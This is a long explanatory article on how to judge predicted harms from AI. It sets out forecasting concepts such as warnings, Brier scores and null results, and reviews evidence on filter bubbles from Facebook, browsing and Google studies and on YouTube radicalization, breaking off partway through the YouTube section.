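# How well did predicted harms from earlier AI deployments hold up?

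## How to judge whether a predicted harm came true

Since 2011, researchers, companies and journalists have predicted that some uses of artificial intelligence would damage public life. Four of these predictions became famous: that personalized websites would shut people inside "filter bubbles" of material they agree with, that social media feeds would drive political camps further apart, that OpenAI's text-writing program GPT-2, which the company at first withheld in 2019, would fill the internet with falsehoods, and that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections. Enough time has passed to compare each prediction with what happened, but the comparison is difficult because people who predict harm often leave out a date, a size or a probability, and because such harms are hard to measure even when they occur.

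A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement on policy. Researchers often measure it by subtracting one survey answer from another. For example, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment in which people in France stopped using Facebook. Participants rated political groups from 0 (dislike) to 10 (very warm feelings), and the researchers subtracted each person's lowest rating from their highest, so someone who answered 8 and 3 had a gap of 5.

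### Forecasts and warnings

A forecast is a statement that a harm will happen, specific enough to check later, while a warning is a statement that a harm could happen, with no probability or date. "AI fakes will swing an election this year" is a rough forecast, whereas "AI fakes could undermine democracy" is a warning, because no outcome could contradict it. The psychologist Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, complained that high-status pundits rely on vague statements. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy.

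Even a phrase that sounds like a probability may not convey a specific one. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts judged a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia to be "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA took that to mean odds of about 65%, then learned that a State Department official had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked colleagues for their own numbers, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recount in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). Vague wording also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of likelihood, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

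A warning can be worth giving even if the predicted harm never happens. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, separate predicting an event from deciding whether to warn of it, which depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, illustrate this decision with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to an alarm, the alarm costs them $60. A wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The village therefore gains, on average, if the boy raises the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. This policy would still be right if as many as 90% of such alarms were false.

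False alarms do harm if they lead people to ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith also considered a simple case where the share of people who heed a warning equals the probability, *p*, at which forecasters issue it. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and precautions cost almost nothing, the average loss is proportional to 1 − *p* + *p*³, which is smallest at *p* = 1/√3, or about 58%. That is close to the 60% threshold that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. For rare events, though, they found that raising the threshold did little to reduce losses.

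People often judge warnings as if they were predictions. After Cyclone Vaianu reached New Zealand in April 2026 and many places escaped the worst, people complained of overreaction. The Spinoff's opinion piece *Severe weather warnings aren’t predictions* (2026) answered that the absence of disaster does not prove the absence of risk. That is right about a single storm, but a long enough run of false alarms is evidence that the risk was overstated. If each warning carried an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of 44 in a row passing without one would be about 1%, so such a run would be good reason to doubt the 10% figure.

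### Four links between a capability and a harm

A predicted harm from AI comes true only if the capability exists, people use it for the harmful purpose, the result reaches many people, and damage follows.

Suppose someone predicts that AI fakes will swing an election this year. By December, anyone can clone a politician's voice for a few dollars, and campaign workers and foreign agents have made hundreds of fake recordings. But most of the recordings drew only a few thousand listeners, journalists exposed the popular ones within hours, and no election result changed. The forecast was right about capability and use but wrong about reach and harm. During the year, it would have seemed to be coming true because every new fake made the news.

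Evidence that a capability exists or has been used is also much easier to find than evidence of its reach or harm. A reporter can demonstrate a capability in an afternoon and document a use by finding one fake. Measuring reach requires data that the platforms hold. Measuring harm requires estimating how people would have voted if the fake had never existed, which nobody can observe. Suppose a candidate loses by 10,000 votes after a fake reaches 200,000 voters. The fake decided the race only if it led more than 5,000 of them, one in forty, to switch from the loser to the winner, and nobody can determine that by counting fakes.

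The probabilities of the links in the chain also multiply. If, for illustration, the chance of the capability is 95%, of harmful use given the capability 90%, of wide reach given that use 30%, and of a changed result given that reach 10%, then the chance of all four is about 2.6%, even though the first two links are each at least 90% likely.

### Verdicts and scores

Five verdicts cover the ways a prediction can turn out. The table applies them to the same invented claim.

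| Verdict | When it applies | "AI fakes will swing an election this year" |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm happened at about the forecast size and time, and evidence ties it to AI | A fake moved more votes than the winning margin |
| Partly borne out | Harm of the forecast kind happened, but it was smaller, came later or fell on other people | A fake cost a candidate a measurable number of votes, though too few to matter |
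| Not borne out | The time has passed, and researchers who could have detected the harm did not find it | Good studies of the close races found no fake that moved votes |
| Too early | The time has not run out, or decisive evidence is still to come | The votes are in, but the studies are not |
| Untestable | No observation could settle the matter | The claim was only that fakes "could threaten democracy" |

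A predicted harm counts as "not borne out" only if there is evidence that it didn't happen, not just a lack of reports that it did. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner applied a similar standard to 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" that the danger was absent, which starts at 67% on the scale they borrowed from climate science. If the evidence was uncertain or disputed, they classified the case as "the jury is still out".

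The Brier score is a standard way to grade a forecast that states a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who says 90% on ten occasions and is right on five averages 0.41, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

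Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The paper gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would score 0.21. Saying "no rain" every time would score 0.30, which is worse, even though it is right on seven occasions out of ten. The forecasts in the example scored about 0.10. Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are double the ones given here.

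A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. When a prediction market put the chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare at 75%, and the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Gardner object that a 75% forecast leaves a 25% chance of exactly that outcome. The miss earns a penalty of 0.56 on the Brier scale, but only a long series of such forecasts could show whether the market's probabilities were any good. Few of the famous predictions about AI came with a probability, so judging them depends mostly on verdicts about whether they came true.

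### What a null result can exclude

Much of the evidence on these predictions comes from studies that looked for an effect and detected none. Readers and researchers tend to take such a null result as proof that there is no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology papers that discussed a nonsignificant finding misread it this way.

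A null result limits how large the effect could plausibly be. Suppose researchers estimate that a set of deepfakes moved a candidate's vote share by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) of 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.2 points, to each side of the estimate, so it runs from −0.9 to 1.5. That range includes zero, so the researchers report no detectable effect, but it also includes a shift of 1 point. The study is good evidence against a claim that the deepfakes moved the vote share by 3 points, but hardly any evidence against a claim that they moved it by 1, which is enough to decide a close race. With four times as many participants, the standard error would halve, and the same estimate would have an interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, which excludes a shift of 1 point.

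Someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the data, how large an effect would matter. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, describes the equivalence test, in which researchers set the smallest meaningful effect and then check whether their data rule out effects that large or larger. Halsey's example compares the heart rates of walking and rutting deer, with a threshold of 10 beats a minute. Two data sets can both show no significant difference, while only one rules out a difference of 10 beats and the other is inconclusive.

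In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed what some of their 23,377 American participants saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, the study would rule out changes of 2.4 points or more. The planned sample was large enough to detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters, so smaller shifts remain possible. These limits apply only to three months of an altered feed, not to the effect of using Facebook for ten years.

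### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Predictions about human affairs can change what happens because people hear them and act. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) contrasted them with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. His main example was a rumor that a sound bank was insolvent, which led depositors to withdraw their money and so ruined the bank. In a footnote, he described the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so much that it "fails to be borne out". A plainer term for this is a self-defeating forecast.

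A prediction about AI can help prevent the harm it describes, because the people who hear it are often the ones who can act on it. If election officials hear that AI-generated fakes will swing the vote, they may rehearse their response, platforms may remove fakes faster, and the election may pass without trouble. The prediction then does not come true, although making it may have benefited the public.

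Anyone whose forecast failed can claim that a response prevented the harm, so that claim needs its own evidence. Relevant evidence includes whether the response came before the harm was due, whether it stopped a specific step toward the harm (for instance, a platform took down a fake that was spreading), and whether places that prepared less suffered more. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is that the forecaster overestimated the danger.

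### Which predictions people remember

People still talk about dramatic forecasts years after they fail, but when a modest forecast comes true, the outcome starts to seem ordinary and they forget that anyone predicted it. Judging forecasters by the examples that come to mind therefore tends to make them seem less accurate than they were.

Lists of false alarms that critics compile to make a point can be misleading. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found only four to be false: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. But the count is also slanted. Hansen and Tickner, who argue openly for precaution, counted an alarm as false only if it had led governments to regulate. They therefore left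 out the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which was among the 88 and was a false alarm by any ordinary standard. This makes 4 in 88 a poor estimate of how often alarms are false.

The four famous AI predictions carry the same risk of bias, because they were chosen for their fame. Considering them alongside harms that drew less attention but grew anyway, such as sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud, partly corrects for this. The correction is only partial because nobody has a complete list of AI predictions made after 2011 from which to draw a fair sample.

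Four predictions are also a very small sample. *Missing data as data* gives a rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in *n* cases, its true rate could plausibly be anything up to 3/*n*. If thirty predictions all failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. The rule is too crude for a sample of four, which needs an exact calculation. Even if all four predictions had failed completely, a true success rate of 53% would still produce that result one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but the predictions about filter bubbles, polarizing feeds and election deepfakes all depend on how easily online material changes political opinions. If opinions are hard to change, all three could fail for the same reason.

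## The filter bubble forecast of 2011 and what people turned out to see

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser argued that personalized websites give each person a private "universe of information". A search engine or social media feed learns from what people click, offers them more of the same and learns from the next clicks, until they see little they disagree with. Pariser called this "invisible autopropaganda" and wrote that it tends to "dramatically amplify confirmation bias", the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, who collected these passages in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), point out that Pariser also had complaints that were less political, such as fewer chance discoveries and too much news about sex and gossip.

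The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument in 2001, warning that the internet would let people sort themselves into like-minded groups, according to *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024). His term was "echo chamber", meaning a group whose members mostly hear views they share, whatever the cause. In a filter bubble, the cause is algorithmic personalization. A conservative who types in the address of Fox News every morning may live in an echo chamber that no algorithm created.

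Pariser didn't say when the effects would occur, or how large they would be beyond "dramatically", so his statements are closer to a warning than a forecast. But they contain two testable claims. The narrowing claim is that personalization reduces the range of views people see, and the polarization claim is that this reduction pushes political camps apart. The narrowing claim could be true without the polarization claim being true, if people who see only agreeable news would have held the same opinions anyway.

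### How much Facebook's ranking removed

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic ran the first large test, reported in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. From July 2014 to January 2015, they followed 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning in their profiles. They scored each news story by the average politics of the people who shared it, and called it "cross-cutting" if it came from the opposite political side to the reader. They then measured how common such stories were among all the stories users shared, those a reader's friends shared, those that appeared on the reader's screen, and those the reader clicked.

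For liberals, friendships made by far the largest difference. If their stories had come from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting, but only 24% of the stories their friends shared were. For conservatives, the share fell from 40% to 35%. Facebook's ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely than an agreeable one to reach a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. At those rates, ranking cut the cross-cutting share from 24% to about 22.5% for liberals and from 35% to about 34% for conservatives. Liberals were 6% less likely to click a cross-cutting story on their screens than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

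Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. That is clearly true of conservatives, but for liberals, ranking removed slightly more than their own clicking choices did. Choice and ranking are also hard to separate, because the ranking depended partly on which sites a user had clicked before. Even so, a loss of one or two percentage points is much smaller than the forecast of a private universe implied.

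Facebook employed and funded the researchers, and the people they studied were not typical users. In a follow-up note, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), they reported that only 25% of active American adult users stated an identifiable leaning, and that these users tended to log in more often. Within the sample, people with weaker leanings had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so the figures may overstate the narrowing for an average user.

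### What people read across the web

People also get news outside their feeds. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) examined browsing records from March to May 2013 that users of Microsoft's Bing Toolbar had agreed to share. Out of 1.2 million people, they kept the 50,383 who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces. They scored each news site by the estimated share of its readers who voted Republican (0.30 for the BBC and 0.59 for Fox News), and each person by the sites they typically read.

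Segregation here is the typical distance between the positions of two people picked at random. If people's positions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that distance is √2 × σ. For opinion pieces that people reached through a search engine, σ was 0.14, so segregation was about 0.20, the gap between the BBC and NBC News. Across all reading, segregation was 0.11, the gap between ABC News and Fox News.

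| How people reached the article | Segregation, news reports | Segregation, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Going directly to a news site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media and web e-mail | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Readers who arrived through social media or search were further apart politically than those who went directly to a news site, as Pariser would have expected, although for news reports the difference was tiny. But readers of Google News, which also personalized its selection, were the closest together. Social media and search also brought people more articles from the opposing side than direct visits did. Readers can be further apart and still see more from the other side, because someone who reads a single mildly liberal site every day sees nothing from the right, while a Facebook user may read several strongly liberal sites and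 occasionally a conservative one.

Many of these readers did see a narrow range of news. Among non-centrists, less than 5% of the partisan articles they read came from the other side. The main reason seems to have been habit. 78% of the readers got most of their news from a single publication, and people reached 79% of the news reports they read by visiting sites directly. Only about 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a substantive news article. These findings are much closer to Sunstein's worry than to Pariser's.

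The records cover only desktop computers in 2013, before many people relied on social media for news. Flaxman and colleagues also could not tell whether the extra distance among social media readers came from the algorithm, like-minded friends or the readers' own choices.

To separate those causes, researchers need to know both what a program offered and what the person picked. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; final version in *Nature*, 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. They collected about 333,000 pages of results, from 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 around the 2020 elections. They scored news sites from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for a site that only Republicans shared.

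In 2018 the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were 0.062 apart in the news Google showed them, 0.106 in the results they clicked and 0.206 in all the news sites they visited. In 2020 the gaps were 0.037, 0.096 and 0.134. In both years, the gap in the sites they visited was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. The 2020 gap in what Google showed is close to the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

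Differences in age, other personal characteristics and search wording largely explained even the small gap in results. Someone who types "obamacare" and someone who types "health care reform" have chosen different search terms before Google ranks anything. A few hundred volunteers cannot represent all Google users, but the pattern was the same in two elections. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of news searches during the 2020 campaign, also describes fears of filter bubbles in search as overstated.

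### The dispute over Facebook in 2020

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for the narrowing claim. The researchers used aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election, about twenty times as many people as in the 2014 data. They compared the political news that users could have seen, the news that the feed showed them and the news they engaged with. Liberal and conservative audiences were already far apart in what they could have seen, further apart in what the feed showed them, and furthest apart in what they engaged with. The researchers also found a substantial body of news that only conservatives consumed.

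Partisan segregation was higher in what people saw than in what they could have seen, and the ranking algorithm seems to have caused the increase. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, disputed this, arguing that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall in that sample and period. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count by website or by article. Suppose liberals and conservatives both read *USA Today*, but liberals read its articles about climate change and conservatives read its articles about crime. Counting by website would miss the segregation that counting by article would show.

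Messing, who co-wrote the earlier Facebook study, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that counting by website makes audiences look less divided than they are, and that the 2020 data do not show a meaningful filter bubble. Messing also cites an experiment from the same issue of *Science*, in which Facebook's ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

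This problem with counting also affects the more reassuring studies. Flaxman et al. and Robertson et al. both scored whole websites, so they would have missed an algorithm that showed liberal readers the liberal articles from a mixed site. Their figures probably understate how much people's reading differed. The two sides of the Facebook dispute agree that audiences for political news were strongly divided by 2020, but disagree about whether ranking added to a division that existed before the algorithm sorted any posts.

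### Why reviews of the research disagree

Counting published papers gives a more alarming impression. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles on social media and classed 69 as supporting the idea, 34 as mixed and 25 as giving it little or no support.

A study's results depended heavily on its method. In 78 of the studies, researchers analyzed digital traces, typically records of who follows, befriends or retweets whom, and they usually found clusters of like-minded people. Researchers who surveyed people about all their sources of news were much more likely to find no echo chamber. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may retweet only Democrats but also watch the evening news and discuss politics with a Republican relative. Results can differ even between two kinds of trace. One study found separate camps in a network of Catalan parliamentary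 ties on Twitter, but not in the retweets.

Most of the 129 studies used the method that tends to find echo chambers, so the count partly reflects which data were easy to get. Hartmann and colleagues add that journals may prefer positive results. They also used "echo chamber" for both Sunstein's idea and Pariser's, but a cluster of like-minded friends is not evidence that an algorithm brought them together. In their reading, recommender systems may have only a limited influence on whether echo chambers form.

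Researchers who specifically study filter bubbles also disagree on what to measure. Albert and colleagues analyzed 40 such studies, chosen from 116 to cover the variety of approaches. Some researchers measured what the system recommends, some what users do with the recommendations, and some what users come to prefer.

Whether researchers find a filter bubble can depend on what they measure. A news app might offer a reader 30 opposing stories in every hundred in both January and June. The reader opens ten of them in January and only three in June, but the reader's opinions don't change. A researcher who examines the recommendations or the opinions will report no bubble, while one who examines the clicks will report a bubble. Albert and colleagues consider a change in preferences the closest match to Pariser's "autopropaganda". The studies of Facebook, browsing and Google measured what people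 saw and clicked, so they provide evidence about the narrowing claim but very little about polarization.

### Putting people in a filter bubble

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues tested the polarization claim in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025). They built a recommender system that filtered news by politics. They gathered articles about migration from 45 American and 39 German news outlets and asked about 3,100 people to rate a few each. The system used the ratings to determine which articles appealed to people on the left, in the center and on the right, and to people with little interest in politics.

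In the main experiment, 1,306 Americans and 1,786 Germans each used one of three versions of the system. The filter bubble version recommended articles liked by people who shared the participant's politics, along with articles similar to the participant's earlier choices. In the balanced version, half of the recommendations based on other people's ratings came from people with different politics. The third version recommended articles at random. In each of five rounds, participants saw the headlines and opening words of six articles and picked one to read. Afterwards they answered questions about immigration and rated the political parties from 0 to 100.

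The filter bubble version made moderate participants' views on immigration slightly more extreme than the random version did. Based on the regression estimates, the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation for the most centrist people in both countries and shrank toward zero for people far to the left or right. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only among moderates, but the evidence that it is limited to them is weak because the difference in effect between moderates and others was not statistically significant in either country.

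The filter bubble version had no detectable effect on people's dislike of opposing parties. In the United States, the estimate for people near the political center was a rise of 5.5 points in the gap between the two parties' ratings, with a standard error of 4.4. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 14, so a rise of 10 points remains possible. The German estimate was more precise and in the opposite direction, a slight decrease in dislike.

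In Germany, the balanced version reduced dislike of other parties among moderates, by about 5 points for the most centrist, but increased it among people with extreme views. It also often failed to broaden what people read. With random recommendations, left-leaning Americans read an average of 1.2 articles out of five that people like them had endorsed. The filter bubble version raised this to 4.5, and the balanced version to 4.4, because participants kept choosing the articles that suited them. Right-leaning Americans, however, read 4.8 such articles in the filter bubble version and 2.0 in the balanced one. A recommender system can therefore narrow what some people read if its designers set it up to filter by politics.

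The experiment covered one topic in one sitting, and participants answered the questions straight after reading. People use a real feed for years, which might let small effects build up, but they also hear other views at work and on television. *Divided by the Algorithm?* (Ludwig, Grote and colleagues), an earlier experiment with 750 people, also reported limited effects on polarization.

### How the two claims score

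For these claims, the "use" link means that platforms adopt personalization and people rely on it, because a filter bubble can form without anyone intending harm.

| Link | Personalization narrows what people see | Narrower news polarizes people |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes. Ludwig and colleagues built a system that did it | Weak. One sitting moved moderates' policy views slightly |
| Use | Yes. Facebook and Google News personalized what they showed | Partial. Real platforms filtered by politics far less strictly than the experimental system |
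| Reach | Wide on Facebook, but in 2013 most news reading began with a direct visit to a news site | Many people had one-sided diets, mostly through habit and friendships |
| Damage | Small. Ranking removed 5% to 8% of opposing news in 2014, and its effect in 2020 is in dispute | No detectable rise in dislike of opponents, though the American estimate was imprecise |

The prediction that personalization would narrow what people see was partly right. Facebook's ranking removed some opposing news in 2014 and may have done so again in 2020, but people's friends and habits narrowed their reading much more. On Google Search, personalization seems to have made almost no political difference.

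The evidence does not support the polarization claim as Pariser stated it. Experiments of this size should have easily detected the effect that "dramatically" implies, at least on policy views, but they found only a slight one in a single group. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although all of these studies would have missed a small effect that builds up over years.

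Both verdicts apply mainly to services where people choose their friends, their search terms or the sites they visit. On TikTok and similar apps, an algorithm selects most of what people watch, so their own choices have less chance to outweigh its influence. Hartmann and colleagues found very few studies of short-video apps, partly because researchers have trouble getting the data. One of those studies, on Douyin, TikTok and Bilibili, found that the feeds encouraged people to see like-minded material.

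## YouTube recommendations and radicalization, 2018 to 2025

In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), an opinion article for the *New York Times*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommender system leads people from ordinary videos to extreme ones, and that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". While watching Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign, Tufekci noticed that YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Tufekci then opened a second account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories, including claims that the US government was behind the attacks of September 11. Even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

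The proposed cause was commercial, since Google earns more from advertising the longer people stay on YouTube. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on the recommender system in 2010 and 2011, wrote in *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* (2019) that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. A system with that goal records how long people watch each video and recommends more of what they watch longest. If people watch shocking videos longer than dull ones, it will recommend shocking videos, even though nobody intended that. Chaslot told the public broadcaster KQED that conspiracy theories do well because people who think everybody else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube. Tufekci added that viewers' tastes adjust, as they do to sugary food, and they seek out ever stronger material.

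Chaslot's inside knowledge was several years old by 2018. YouTube says it had by then changed its system to favor viewer satisfaction, measured by likes, dislikes, surveys and other signals. *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) called Tufekci's exercise unscientific but noted that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation had reached similar conclusions.

YouTube radicalizes people in this way only if it recommends videos more extreme than the ones they are watching, they watch those videos, and their views become more extreme as a result. Tufekci had evidence only that YouTube recommended such videos. Her article also gave no rate or date, so it was closer to a warning than a forecast. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Tufekci's argument went further than Pariser's,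 because each recommendation in what she called a "rabbit hole" is more extreme than the last.

### Commenters who moved to the far right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for radicalization in more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. Some were mainstream media channels, and the researchers sorted the rest into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" entertain white supremacist ideas but disown the ideology. The "alt-right" promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers then checked whether people who had commented only on the milder channels commented on alt-right videos in later years.

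Among people who commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% commented on an alt-right video in 2018. The figure was below 4% for people who started on mainstream media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

Commenters also moved from the alt-right to milder channels. Of those who commented only on alt-right videos in 2017 and could be tracked, 45% commented on an alt-lite video in 2018 and 54% on a mainstream media video. These high rates are unsurprising, since alt-lite and mainstream channels had far larger audiences, but they suggest that some of the apparent radicalization was just active commenters trying more channels.

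Comments also can't show how people found a video. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who followed them at random. Simulated viewers who started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the kind that Tufekci described, the figure was about 0.05%. The simulation ignored personalization, and the researchers warned that YouTube might have promoted the alt-right more widely in earlier years.

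### Audits with automated accounts

Other researchers tested only what YouTube recommends. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and concluded that the system favored mainstream and politically neutral material over radical content, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). They did not observe personalized recommendations. The *Systematic review* of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content found that most studies had the same limitation. This matters because Tufekci's claim is about what the system recommends once it knows a viewer's tastes.

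Haroon and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 automated accounts their own viewing histories. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues argued that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme content. But the recommendations grew only slightly more extreme as an account followed one recommendation after another, an increase that Haroon and colleagues called "substantively small". These findings support the idea of a filter bubble better than that of a rabbit hole.

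Audits disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Brown and colleagues asked real users to follow recommendations on their own accounts and found a lean toward the center-right whatever the user's politics. The experiment in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 automated accounts and found a lean to the left. Automated accounts click according to a rule and have no opinions to change, so audits that use them can show what YouTube recommends but not what people choose or come to believe.

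### Who watches extremist channels

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved the YouTube pages they viewed. The researchers used experts' lists to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as the white supremacist David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The most prominent alternative channel was Joe Rogan's.

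Only 6% of participants watched any extremist videos, and 15% watched any alternative ones. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of such channels. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to another website, such as a social media site or a search engine, compared with about 41% for other videos.

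Viewers' attitudes also predicted what they watched. Most participants had answered questions about women and Black Americans in 2018. Chen and colleagues used those answers to estimate that people with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend less than a minute a week on alternative channels, while people with the highest score would spend more than six hours.

To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, one after another.

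| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants followed such a path to an extremist channel. That is a small share, but 1% of American adults is more than two million people, and Chen and colleagues regard their counts as a lower bound. However, the figures cover people who watched at least one such video, whether or not it changed their views.

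The importance of subscribers is also ambiguous, because someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would look, in 2020, like a person who had sought it out. Even the attitudes that Chen and colleagues measured in 2018 could partly reflect earlier viewing.

An earlier study led by Homa Hosseinmardi (2021) avoids some of this problem because its browsing records run from 2016 to 2019. As Chen and colleagues report, 36% to 41% of visits to alternative and extreme videos came from outside YouTube, and 36% to 39% came from other YouTube videos. Recommendations could therefore have played a substantial part, but how large a part can't be determined from these records because they don't include what YouTube recommended.

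### Separating the algorithm from the viewer's taste

If someone watches many far-right videos, the cause may be the recommendations, the person's taste, or both. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used viewing histories recorded in 2021 and 2022 from 125 members of a large American panel. Of these members, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right news in varying amounts.

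For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed recommendations blindly. One always played the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from the suggestions there, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by how partisan its channel was and calculated

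preference = partisanship of the real person's path − partisanship of the recommended path.

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The results were positive on average for all three rules. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news and small for centrists.

The results for the 32 centrists test Tufekci's claim better than the results for far-right viewers, despite the small sample. Almost any rule for choosing videos would look moderate compared with the choices of someone who watches far-right videos all day. If recommendations led viewers down a rabbit hole, the centrists' accounts should have moved toward extreme material over 60 videos, but they did not.

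In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions in the sidebar almost disappeared within about 30 videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a longer history.

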